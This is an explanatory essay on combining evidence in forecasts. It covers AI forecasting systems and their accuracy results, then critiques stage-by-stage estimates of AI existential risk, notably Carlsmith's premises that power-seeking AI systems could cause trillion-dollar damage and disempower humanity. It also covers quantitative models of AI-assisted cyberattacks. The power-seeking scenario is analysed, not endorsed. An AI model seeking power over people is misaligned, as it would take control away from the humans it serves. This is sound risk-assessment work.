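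A forecaster with several pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by each in turn. Suppose the starting probability is 0.30, one factor favors the event (1.5) and another counts against it (0.8). Then:

0.30/0.70 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.514, and 0.514/1.514 = 0.34.

This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known. Among approved drugs, for example, knowing one piece of evidence shouldn't help anyone guess another, and the same must hold among rejected drugs. Otherwise the forecaster counts the same evidence twice. A cause that doubles the odds raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.46. If the forecaster enters it as both "strong trial data" and "analysts are optimistic", when the analysts are optimistic only because of the trial data, the probability rises to 0.63.

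Hiring sales staff causes the same problem in the drug example. On its own, it raises the forecast from 0.36 to 0.56, an odds multiplier of 2.26. Applying both this multiplier and the trial's 2.67 gives 0.77. But if the company hires only because the trial succeeded, the forecast should stay at 0.60, the same as with the trial alone.

### Starting from a quantitative model

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, describe an AI forecaster called AuditForecast that multiplies odds in this way. It works in three stages:

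1. **Base probability.** The agent looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, searches for the numbers the model needs, and runs code to calculate a probability.
2. **Factors.** The agent lists current developments that the model leaves out and finds evidence for each. It drops anything that the base probability already reflects, and merges factors that share a cause.
3. **Combination.** The agent gives each factor an odds multiplier and multiplies them all together with the base odds.

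One question was whether Apple's stock would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The latest price was $296.71, so it had to rise by 1.1%, and a typical daily move was about 1.5%. A standard model of stock prices, which assumes that rises and falls are about equally likely, gave a base probability of 0.236. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then adjusted the odds for three factors. It multiplied them by 0.85 because stock index futures had fallen overnight, by 0.78 because Apple had traded above $300 on four days in a row but had closed above it only once, and by 1.12 because Apple's recent earnings were strong and it was buying back shares. This lowered the forecast to 0.19, and the stock did not close above $300.

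The calculation is easy to follow, but the model's multipliers are judgments, and no record of similar cases supports 0.78 over 0.9. The factors also aren't all causes. A fall in index futures, for example, is mostly an indicator of how the market will open.

The base probability can depend on judgment too. For a baseball game between the Seattle Mariners and the St. Louis Cardinals, the agent started from the share of games each team had won (42% and 58%). The standard formula turns these into a 34% chance for Seattle. Because the season was young, the agent pulled both records towards average and used 47% instead. Two factors, the venue and the pitchers, then raised the forecast to 56%. From 34%, the same factors would have given 43%. The agent's decision about how far to adjust the records therefore mattered more than both factors together. (Seattle won.)

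### How accurate AuditForecast is

Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an ordinary agent that uses the same model, searches the web and then estimates a probability. They tested both with GPT-5.4 on 831 live questions that resolved within a week. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Source of questions | Number | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
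| Kalshi | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| FutureX | 49 | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | – |

The average gain over all the questions is about 0.014. If the noise per question is similar to that in the FutureSearch experiment, the gain is about three standard errors, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. But that calculation assumes the questions are independent, and many of them concern stock prices in the same few weeks.

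The FutureX result is the least reliable. Cao and colleagues' averages for the two difficulty levels imply that only about five of the 49 questions were at the easier level, and that those five account for more than half of the improvement. With the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, AuditForecast improved the FutureX score only from 0.1223 to 0.1211.

The gains also varied by subject. On Polymarket, AuditForecast improved the score from 0.1599 to 0.1257 for cryptocurrency questions but only from 0.2538 to 0.2517 for sports, which is still slightly worse than always answering 50%.

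### How much do the factors add?

The category averages imply that about three-quarters of the Polymarket questions were about stocks, for which textbook models exist. AuditForecast may therefore do well because it considers additional factors or because it runs a good model.

When Cao and colleagues tested the system without the factors, its Brier score was worse for all three language models on all three sources of questions. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved this to 0.0938. Two specialized time-series models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, scored about 0.124.

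The factors therefore improved the score by 0.004. On Polymarket's stock questions, a somewhat different set, the whole system beat the ordinary agent by 0.011. If the two sets are comparable, roughly a third of the gain came from the factors, and the rest came from the quantitative model and the search for its inputs.

The base probabilities for stocks were also more accurate than the market prices. This suggests Polymarket's prices on these questions weren't very accurate, so beating them is less impressive than beating the market on an election.

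A smaller test, on 37 events, comes closer to isolating the formula:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base probability alone | 0.0802 |
| Factors combined by multiplying odds | 0.0764 |
| Factors added and subtracted as percentage points | 0.0807 |
| Factors weighed in prose | 0.0815 |
| Odds multiplied without merging factors that share a cause | 0.0824 |

The largest difference is 0.006, and with 37 events all of these differences could be due to chance. Their order does make sense, since the factors helped only when the agent multiplied odds and avoided double counting. Without the check for shared causes, the forecasts were slightly worse than the base probability.

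Cao and colleagues also had a language model judge each factor in the stock questions against what had happened. It rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction, compared with about half expected from guessing, and 66% as about the right size. Such ratings are unreliable because a sensible factor can look wrong in hindsight after an unlucky day. But when the sizes were wrong, they were much more often too large than too small, which suggests that developers should move multipliers closer to 1.

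The agent also missed some important factors. A ceasefire involving Iran was a major reason for a stock market rally in April, but the agent included it as a factor in only about half of its forecasts for one day of that rally. It had often found the news in its searches but not made it a factor.

### Causal chains and Noisy-OR

*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more explicitly causal method. A language model reads a collection of documents, extracts causal links in which one thing *causes*, *enables* or *prevents* another, and gives each link a strength between 0 and 1. A program then looks for chains of up to four links that end at something the question is about.

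The score of a chain is the product of its link strengths, with lower weights for old or indirect evidence. A chain of three links, each with a strength of 0.8, scores at most 0.51. Each "prevents" link reverses the direction of the chain, so the program can sort chains into those that favor the event and those that count against it.

Many chains are nearly identical, so the program goes through each group from the strongest chain to the weakest and discards any chain that overlaps too much with one it has already kept. Two chains overlap too much if more than half of the different links in the pair appear in both. In one test, this reduced the average number of chains per question from 31 to 13.

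The program combines the remaining chains in each group with *Noisy-OR*, which takes one minus the probability that every cause fails. Suppose two chains with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 favor the approval of a drug. Their combined score is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.70.

If one chain with a score of 0.3 counts against approval, the program compares the two groups as odds:

(1 + 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.30)/(1 + 0.30) = 3.05,

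or a probability of 0.75. If the program had kept three copies of the 0.5 chain, the favorable score would be 1 − 0.5³ × 0.6 = 0.925 and the probability would be 0.93.

The formula can still inflate probabilities after overlapping chains are removed. Ten separate chains that each score only 0.3, with none on the other side, give a probability of 0.986. The number of chains partly reflects how much people have written about the subject, and different chains can still depend on a common cause. Listing many ways for an event to happen inflates its probability in the same way. The formula also has no base rate, so with no chains it returns 0.5 whether the question is about a routine product launch or a war.

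### Why the causal estimate is not used alone

CHAIN therefore blends the causal estimate with the language model's own forecast. The causal estimate gets more weight, up to 60%, when there are many strong chains and when they don't all point the same way. If the program finds no chains, it uses only the model's own forecast.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether IBM would launch a product named "Sovereign Core" by the end of February 2026. The program kept 39 chains, 34 in favor and 5 against, and Noisy-OR produced a probability of 0.99999. The model's own forecast was 0.60. With the maximum weight, the blend was

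0.6 × 0.99999 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.84.

IBM launched the product, so the causal estimate of 0.99999 would have scored slightly better than the blend. But nobody could reasonably be that sure. The chains showed that IBM was expanding into this kind of product, which is weak evidence that it would launch one with a particular name by a particular deadline. The blend has the better expected Brier score unless more than 92% of such events happen. If IBM hadn't launched the product, the blend would have scored 0.71 and the causal estimate 1, the worst possible score.

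### What CHAIN's results show

Liu and colleagues tested CHAIN on eight sets of 128 questions, using three models that are now about two years old. For four of the sets, the causal links came from documents from the same source as the questions. For the other four, CHAIN had to use the documents from the first four.

| Model | Same source: direct | Same source: CHAIN | Other sources: direct | Other sources: CHAIN |
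|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.269 | 0.188 | 0.265 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.254 | 0.185 | 0.242 | 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.244 | 0.179 | 0.244 | 0.219 |

These are large gains over a weak starting point. The models made the direct forecasts without any documents and did about as well as answering 50% every time. In a stricter test on the second group of questions, CHAIN and three other retrieval methods all used new documents chosen to fit the subject. CHAIN scored 0.226 and the best of the others 0.230.

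Extra calls to the model don't explain the improvement. Averaged over all eight sets, a single direct forecast from DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.235, an average of five direct forecasts scored 0.231, and CHAIN, which made about as many calls as the five forecasts, scored 0.199. But CHAIN used about five times as much text as the five forecasts, including material from the documents.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. They report that with DeepSeek-V3, the average Brier score worsened from 0.199 to 0.212 without the weights for recent and direct evidence, to 0.208 without Noisy-OR, and to 0.202 with a fixed blend. Each part seems to help, but the system keeps most of its advantage over direct forecasts when any one of them is removed.

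The causal formula can't account for the whole gain, because the program found no usable chains for 49% of the forecasts. The causal estimate's weight averaged only about 22% across all forecasts. The remaining weight went to the model's own forecast, which it made after reading summaries, past events and contradictions drawn from the same documents.

Another test altered the causal links but left the model's own forecasts unchanged. Randomly reassigning the strengths among the links changed the Brier score by only 0.0002, so the strengths the language model gave to individual links hardly mattered. Reversing every link made the score worse by 0.020, to about 0.219, so the direction of the causes does matter. Even then, CHAIN was more accurate than a direct forecast without documents (0.235), so much of its advantage probably comes from the documents.

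### Branching timelines

A forecaster can also combine causes by following them forward in time. In *WorldFork*, Wen and Gui describe an agent that splits a question into timelines with different actors and constraints, and gives each timeline a share of the probability. This is roughly like the scenario split in the drug example, but with many scenarios that keep dividing.

On 24 past events, branching improved the Brier score to 0.214, from 0.282 for following a single timeline. The single-timeline version did worse than always answering 50%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Branching did better on 17 of the 24 events (p = 0.064). In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui call the results descriptive because they tried several comparisons and the model may have known some outcomes.

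An equal blend of the branching forecast and a direct one scored 0.205. This puts a limit on how much branching could have beaten the direct forecast. For an average of two forecasts,

blend's score = average of the two scores − (average squared gap between them)/4,

so the direct forecasts must have scored 0.196 plus half the average squared gap. If the two typically differed by less than 19 percentage points, the direct forecasts were the more accurate ones.

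### When the model's own judgment wins

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared explicitly multiplying odds with relying on a model's overall judgment, and multiplying odds did worse. Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, searches the web in up to ten steps. After each step it rewrites a short *belief state*, which contains a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. Despite the system's name, the model updates the probability by judgment, not by Bayes' theorem.

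For the explicit version, Murphy used the same search results and asked Gemini 3 Flash two separate questions about each batch: how typical the text would be, from 0 to 10, if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if it weren't. The odds multiplier is the first rating divided by the second, after adding 0.5 to each to avoid dividing by zero. For example, ratings of 7 and 4 give 7.5/4.5 = 1.67.

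Because successive search results overlap, Murphy also raised each multiplier to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.35, the multiplier of 1.67 shrinks to 1.20, and with α = 0, the evidence has no effect.

Murphy reports a *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives 50. The table adds the equivalent Brier scores for the 80 questions in this test.

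| Method | Best α | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's overall judgment | – | 70.38 | 0.088 |
| Multipliers from summarized evidence, rated in light of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 65.73 | 0.117 |
| Multipliers from raw search results, each rated alone | 0.05 | 63.11 | 0.136 |
| Starting probability only | – | 63.08 | 0.136 |

The best formula improved on the starting probability by about 40% as much as the model's own judgment did. When Gemini rated each batch of search results alone, the multipliers were almost useless. The formulas did worse than the model's own judgment even though Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions, which favors the formulas. However, Murphy's main system uses the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of the gap may be due to the model that rated the evidence.

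The belief state itself helped the Gemini models but not GPT-5.4. On about 400 ForecastBench questions, adding it to an otherwise similar agent raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly on questions from prediction markets. It lowered GPT-5.4's index by 0.4, which could be due to chance. Repeated runs also agreed more closely with the belief state for the Gemini models, but not for GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ.

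### When the formula wins

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a similar method. The starting probability comes from past data if possible; otherwise, one model call estimates it without seeing any evidence. Separate calls then judge each piece of evidence alone, describing in words how strongly it supports each answer. A program converts these descriptions to numbers, keeps one piece from each group that relies on the same source, and combines the rest with Bayes' theorem. For comparison, the same model read all the evidence at once and gave its own forecast.

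| Model | Brier score, all evidence at once | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 |

The formula was clearly better for two of the five models, slightly better for one and about even for the other two. Some of the benchmark's questions required an agent to find an existing fact online instead of making a forecast. Combining clues about a fact may be easier than judging how several causes will interact.

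On a smaller set of questions, Chen and colleagues tested LEAP with parts of the method removed. The full method scored 0.206, compared with 0.269 for reading all the evidence at once (lower is better). Without a starting probability, LEAP scored 0.281, which is worse than not using the formula at all. Without the grouping by source, it scored 0.230. They also gave the comparison method LEAP's starting probability and averaged two of its forecasts, so that both methods used about the same amount of text. The comparison method improved only to 0.250, so neither the starting probability nor the extra computing explains most of LEAP's advantage on these questions.

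### What could reconcile the results

Several differences between the experiments could explain why odds multiplication helped Cao's and Chen's forecasters but not Murphy's.

LEAP tested its formula against a weaker baseline than Murphy did. LEAP's baseline was a small or inexpensive model that read everything in one pass and was often overconfident. Judging the evidence piece by piece and combining it cautiously would correct much of that overconfidence. Murphy's baseline was a system that revised its forecast after every search. Similarly, in experiments by Madhwal and colleagues, ready-made subquestions helped weaker models but not the strongest ones. AuditForecast fits this pattern less well because it also helped GPT-5.4, though largely by supplying a quantitative model.

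Another difference is that AuditForecast started from a base probability that was already accurate before the agent considered any factors. Murphy's formula started from the market price if there was one and from 0.5 otherwise, so its accuracy depended much more on the multipliers.

The evidence also differed. AuditForecast's agent picks a few factors and explains why each one isn't already in the base probability. Murphy's formula needed a multiplier for every batch of search results, and the batches averaged about 7,600 characters. It is hard to say how typical a page of old prices would be if a stock were about to rise. Asking for the multiplier directly did even worse in Murphy's test, because the multipliers were too large and often in the wrong direction. AuditForecast also asks for multipliers directly, but only for factors it has already narrowed down and checked, and many were still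 too large.

Finally, some evidence matters only in combination. One of Murphy's examples is whether WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecast stayed at 0.65 for most of the search, then fell to 0.28 in the last step without any new search result. The model had connected two earlier clues: the address of the map page suggested an old static page, and the site's maps were images that somebody had to edit by hand. The name did not appear in time. A formula that rates each clue separately would probably not have captured this connection. But the other four runs missed it too, and the average of the five forecasts was 0.57.

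A direct test would give one strong model a base probability and a short list of factors for each of many questions, then compare the forecasts from multiplying odds with the model's own judgment based on the same information. The 37-event test by Cao and colleagues has nearly this design but is far too small.

A developer who uses multipliers can check them against past questions. As in Murphy's test, the developer raises every multiplier to the same power α and finds the α that gives the best Brier score, preferably on different questions from those used for the final test. If the best α is 0.35, a multiplier of 2 should count as only 1.27, which raises a base probability of 0.30 to 0.35 instead of 0.46. If the best α is close to zero, the developer should leave the factors out and use the base probability.

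## Judging AI risk estimates built from stages

Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk come from multiplying the probabilities of several stages. Nobody can score these estimates yet, because most of the events are decades away and the worst might leave no one alive to score them. But readers can check how much the result depends on each stage, whether every stage is necessary, and whether the later probabilities take the earlier stages into account.

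### Six premises that multiply to 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI causes an *existential catastrophe*, roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

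The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns show how the final result changes if that probability alone falls or rises by ten points.

| Premise | Probability | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
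| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

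The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051.

Changing any one probability by ten points moves the result by little more than one point at most. The premises at 40% matter most, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%. If all six probabilities fall by ten points, the result drops to 1.6%, about a third of the original estimate. If they all rise by ten points (the last one to 100%), it climbs to 12.7%, about two and a half times the original. Errors of ten points are plausible, because it is hard to see how anyone could tell a 40% chance of disempowerment from a 50% one.

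Carlsmith reports that low and high estimates for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and that even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which arguments came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not change the probabilities of the six premises. Raising each of them by ten percentage points would be about enough to bring the overall estimate above 10%.

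Carlsmith also tries to guard against the multiple-stage fallacy by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. Their probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, close to the original result. This is only weak evidence that the number of stages didn't matter, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

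### What other people gave for the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the argument and give their own numbers. Among the twelve whose reviews it published, the overall probability ranged from 0.00002% (David Thorstad, a philosopher) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI). Soares explains his figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

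Comparing these overall probabilities with the products should show whether multiplying makes people's estimates too low. Ten reviewers gave numbers for all six premises. Eight of them gave an overall probability within one percentage point of the product, so they probably just multiplied. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65%, though his premises multiply to 44%, and Soares also went above his product, which was 69%. Both were worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so their higher estimates aren't surprising.

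In 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy, Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. Each running product in the table is the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters (median) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
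| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

When asked for the overall probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain the gap, but so could multiplying medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 10% and 80%, a second gives 20% and 20%, and a third gives 80% and 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's own estimates gives 8%, 4% and 8%, with a median of 8%. Multiplying the median for each premise gives only 4%, even though no forecaster made a mistake.

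When the probabilities of the first four premises are multiplied together, Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the chance that AI systems cause over a trillion dollars in damage by seeking power (14% and 10%). They disagree about whether such a disaster would lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts that chance at 38%, while the superforecasters' numbers imply 2%.

Most of that gap comes from the fifth premise. The sixth is partly an ethical question, since someone might think a future run by AI systems would be good. If the superforecasters had given the sixth premise Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their estimates would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

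Carlsmith did not find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive enough to move far towards their numbers. Their record is also less proven on questions about the distant future than on short-term ones.

### Many routes to catastrophe, or many conditions for survival?

Soares objects to treating catastrophe as a series of stages that must all occur, with survival as the default if any one doesn't. People who try to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each stage about 50%. Multiplying these gives about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the multi-stage format.

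The same format can make survival look unlikely. In an example from Soares, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy (75%), and researchers approach it seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares uses the numbers, without endorsing them, to show that the answer can depend on which outcome the forecaster breaks into stages. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, catastrophe requires all six conditions in Carlsmith's model, whereas for Soares any one of several conditions could cause it.

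Carlsmith replied that this example works only if survival really requires all three conditions. A good research community might solve a hard problem, or a poor one might solve an easy problem in ten years. If humanity had even a 30% chance of surviving without all three, its total chance would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 0.46,

or about twice the product. Carlsmith also thinks that some events really do need many things to happen, and gives the example of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark attacks. Forecasters therefore have to look at the particular event to decide how many stages it has.

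If Carlsmith's judgment is right, routes to disaster that the stages leave out explain only a small part of the gap between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith agrees that the product is a lower bound, because it omits cases such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and doubts that they make up more than half the risk. If they made up half, the estimate would double to about 10%.

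The rest of the gap comes from the probabilities themselves. On the three-premise version, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, 35% and 20%. The largest part comes from the last premise, that such systems would cause a catastrophe. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so there might never be a smaller disaster to learn from. If there were one, Soares expects governments to fail to act on the warning, as with COVID-19. Carlsmith points to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, but was considering whether the fifth premise should be more closely tied to the fourth.

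They also discussed what could make several premises true together. Carlsmith's candidates include very fast AI progress, a generally incompetent response from society, and the possibility that the most pessimistic researchers are right about many things. The last one links the premises in the same way that the stages are linked in the drug example, where the colleague turns out to be right about the first few.

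In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises a related problem with models in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. Grossi argues that someone who has no idea how likely the layers are to hold should give disaster a higher probability than might first seem right, because of how the layers depend on one another.

### Giving each premise a range

A forecaster who is unsure whether to give a premise a probability of 10% or 90% can calculate the product with each. Suppose there are two independent premises, and for each one, 10% and 90% are equally likely to be the right probability. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, but their median is 9%.

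Both numbers are correct. The 25% is the forecaster's probability that both premises are true, and is the right one to use for a bet. The 9% describes a typical case. The product is below 10% three times out of four, but in the remaining case it is high enough to raise the average to 25%.

An entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk applied this idea to Carlsmith's premises. The contest's sponsor, the Future Fund, put the risk at about 15% if advanced AI was invented, and said an estimate below 3% would be a major change. The entrant surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of the premises that left out the date and the question of whether advanced AI would be invented. A program then picked one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

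About half of the simulated products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low probabilities a lot of influence. The survey answers gave 18.7% without the simulation. The simple mean of the simulated products was close to the Future Fund's figure.

The essay shows that a single percentage can hide a wide range of possibilities, but not that the risk is only 1.6%. If the simulated products stand for cases that might be the real one, the probability of catastrophe is their mean, as in the small example, where it was 25%. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several people's forecasts, but each simulated product mixes the answers of as many as six people, so it isn't any one person's forecast.

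Mixing the answers also removes any correlation between the premises. In the small example, if the two premises are always both 10% or both 90%, the product is 1% or 81%. The mean is then 41% instead of 25%, and half of the cases are below 10% instead of three-quarters.

Ten of Carlsmith's reviewers gave numbers for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's own numbers gives products that average 17%, with a median of about 6%. Averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying gives about 8%, which is also the mean that randomly mixing the reviewers' answers would produce. This is less than half the 17% average because reviewers who find one premise likely tend to find the others likely too. Carlsmith had already noted that drawing random values for the premises fails to capture some correlations.

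Critics of the essay also pointed out that the simulation varies the numbers but keeps Carlsmith's structure. That structure leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and including them would raise the estimate.

Its most useful result may be about which premise to study. The question of whether an AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity was one of the best at distinguishing the low-risk cases from the high-risk ones. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave humanity about a one-in-four chance of stopping a misbehaving AI, while the others gave it about a one-in-two chance. This question is close to the fifth premise, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most.

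### Ten stages to transformative AI

A longer chain produced a much lower estimate for a related question. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor and companies will have deployed it at scale. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They wrote the essay for a contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

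| Stage, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| 2. Someone invents a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| 3. Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| 4. Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| 5. Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
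| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| 8. Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| 10. Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds." But they argue that they avoided the two obvious mistakes of forgetting other routes and failing to condition on earlier stages. They kept the stages general and didn't assume any particular algorithm. They also adjusted the later probabilities in both directions, because in a world close to achieving such AI they expect faster construction of chip factories but also a greater risk of war and strict regulation.

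The last five stages are still a problem because they may repeat risks already counted in the first five. A war that stopped most chip production would probably also prevent the fifth stage, which requires huge numbers of chips. If the world has got through that stage, most such wars can't have happened, so the chance of avoiding them should be well above the estimated 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some stages might make more sense in a different order. If their first five probabilities assume that nothing derails progress, multiplying all the stages together is fine. If those probabilities already allow for wars and depressions, the last five stages count some of the same risks twice. The first five probabilities alone multiply to 1.1%, so double counting could have lowered the result by a factor of up to 2.7.

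The third and fifth stages also both depend on how much computing such AI needs, which is unknown. If it needs little, it will be cheap to run and won't require many new factories. The paper describes making 100,000 silicon wafers for it as easy and making a billion as nearly impossible. The fifth stage should therefore be much more likely once the third has happened. The 46% estimate for the fifth stage is meant to allow for this, but even raising it to 80% would increase the final result only to 0.7%.

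### What has changed since 2023

As of December 2026, the first stage looks more likely than it did when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave it 60%. They argued partly that AI still struggled with tasks such as driving, and described Waymo as short of human-level performance after 14 years of work. Waymo has since extended its driverless taxi service to several American cities. AI has also caught up with very good human forecasters on short-term questions, and answering these takes research and judgment across many subjects.

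That progress doesn't refute their estimate, because they expected "stunning advancements" that would still fall short of their definition. Even if the first two stages were now certain, the product would be only 1.7%.

No war, pandemic, depression or regulation has derailed AI so far. If the risks in the last five stages were spread evenly from mid-2023 to the start of 2043, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to 45%. If the first two stages are also treated as certain, the product rises to about 2%. The true adjustment is probably smaller, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely as AI gets closer to replacing human workers.

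Most of what remains depends on cost and scale. Even if the other eight stages were certain, the third (cost) and fifth (scale) would limit the result to 7.4%. The 16% for the third stage relies on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, with a margin of four orders of magnitude either way. The prices actually charged for finished AI work are now a better guide, at least for work on a computer, and are the first thing to check when updating the forecast.

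An AI catastrophe also doesn't require every stage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a superintelligent system would need to design a deadly virus only once, so the system's hourly cost wouldn't matter. It also wouldn't need cheap robots that could do nearly every job. Their 0.4% therefore can't serve as an upper limit on existential risk by 2043, even if it correctly answers the question they asked.

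### Splitting cyberattacks into steps

Newer risk models apply decomposition to harms that already happen. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates the yearly damage from four factors:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

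Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the damage slightly more than doubles, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07.

The models further split the chance of success into the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. Small improvements in these steps compound in the same way.

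Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk from attackers with little or no help from AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a certain difficulty on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one of the nine risk models, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed them, and revised them (a *Delphi study*). Language models playing the roles of different experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. A program then drew random values from the estimates many times to get a range for the total damage.

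In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increases. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), looked at one step in more detail, asking experts to estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds in developing and deploying malware. Eleven of the 20 people invited took part, and seven of them answered every question. The baseline was a 25% chance of success without a language model, and the experts' answers implied that models available at the time might add 5–10%.

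The experiments on quantities suggest that decomposition is useful here, because the total damage from a type of attack is a large and uncertain number. It is less clear whether the parts are easier to estimate than the total. Murray and colleagues' human experts disagreed much more about how AI would change the quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about how it would change the probabilities.

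### Have the parts been checked?

The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates for quantities were often lower. They were also less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. Their lower uncertainty is no reason to trust them more, because they may share the same errors.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists four tests of the simulated experts:

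- whether they can predict how hard the benchmark tasks are from descriptions
- whether they expect more help from AI that can solve harder tasks
- whether their estimates move in the right direction when the attacker becomes more skilled or the defender better prepared
- whether their estimates follow the same trends as those of human experts

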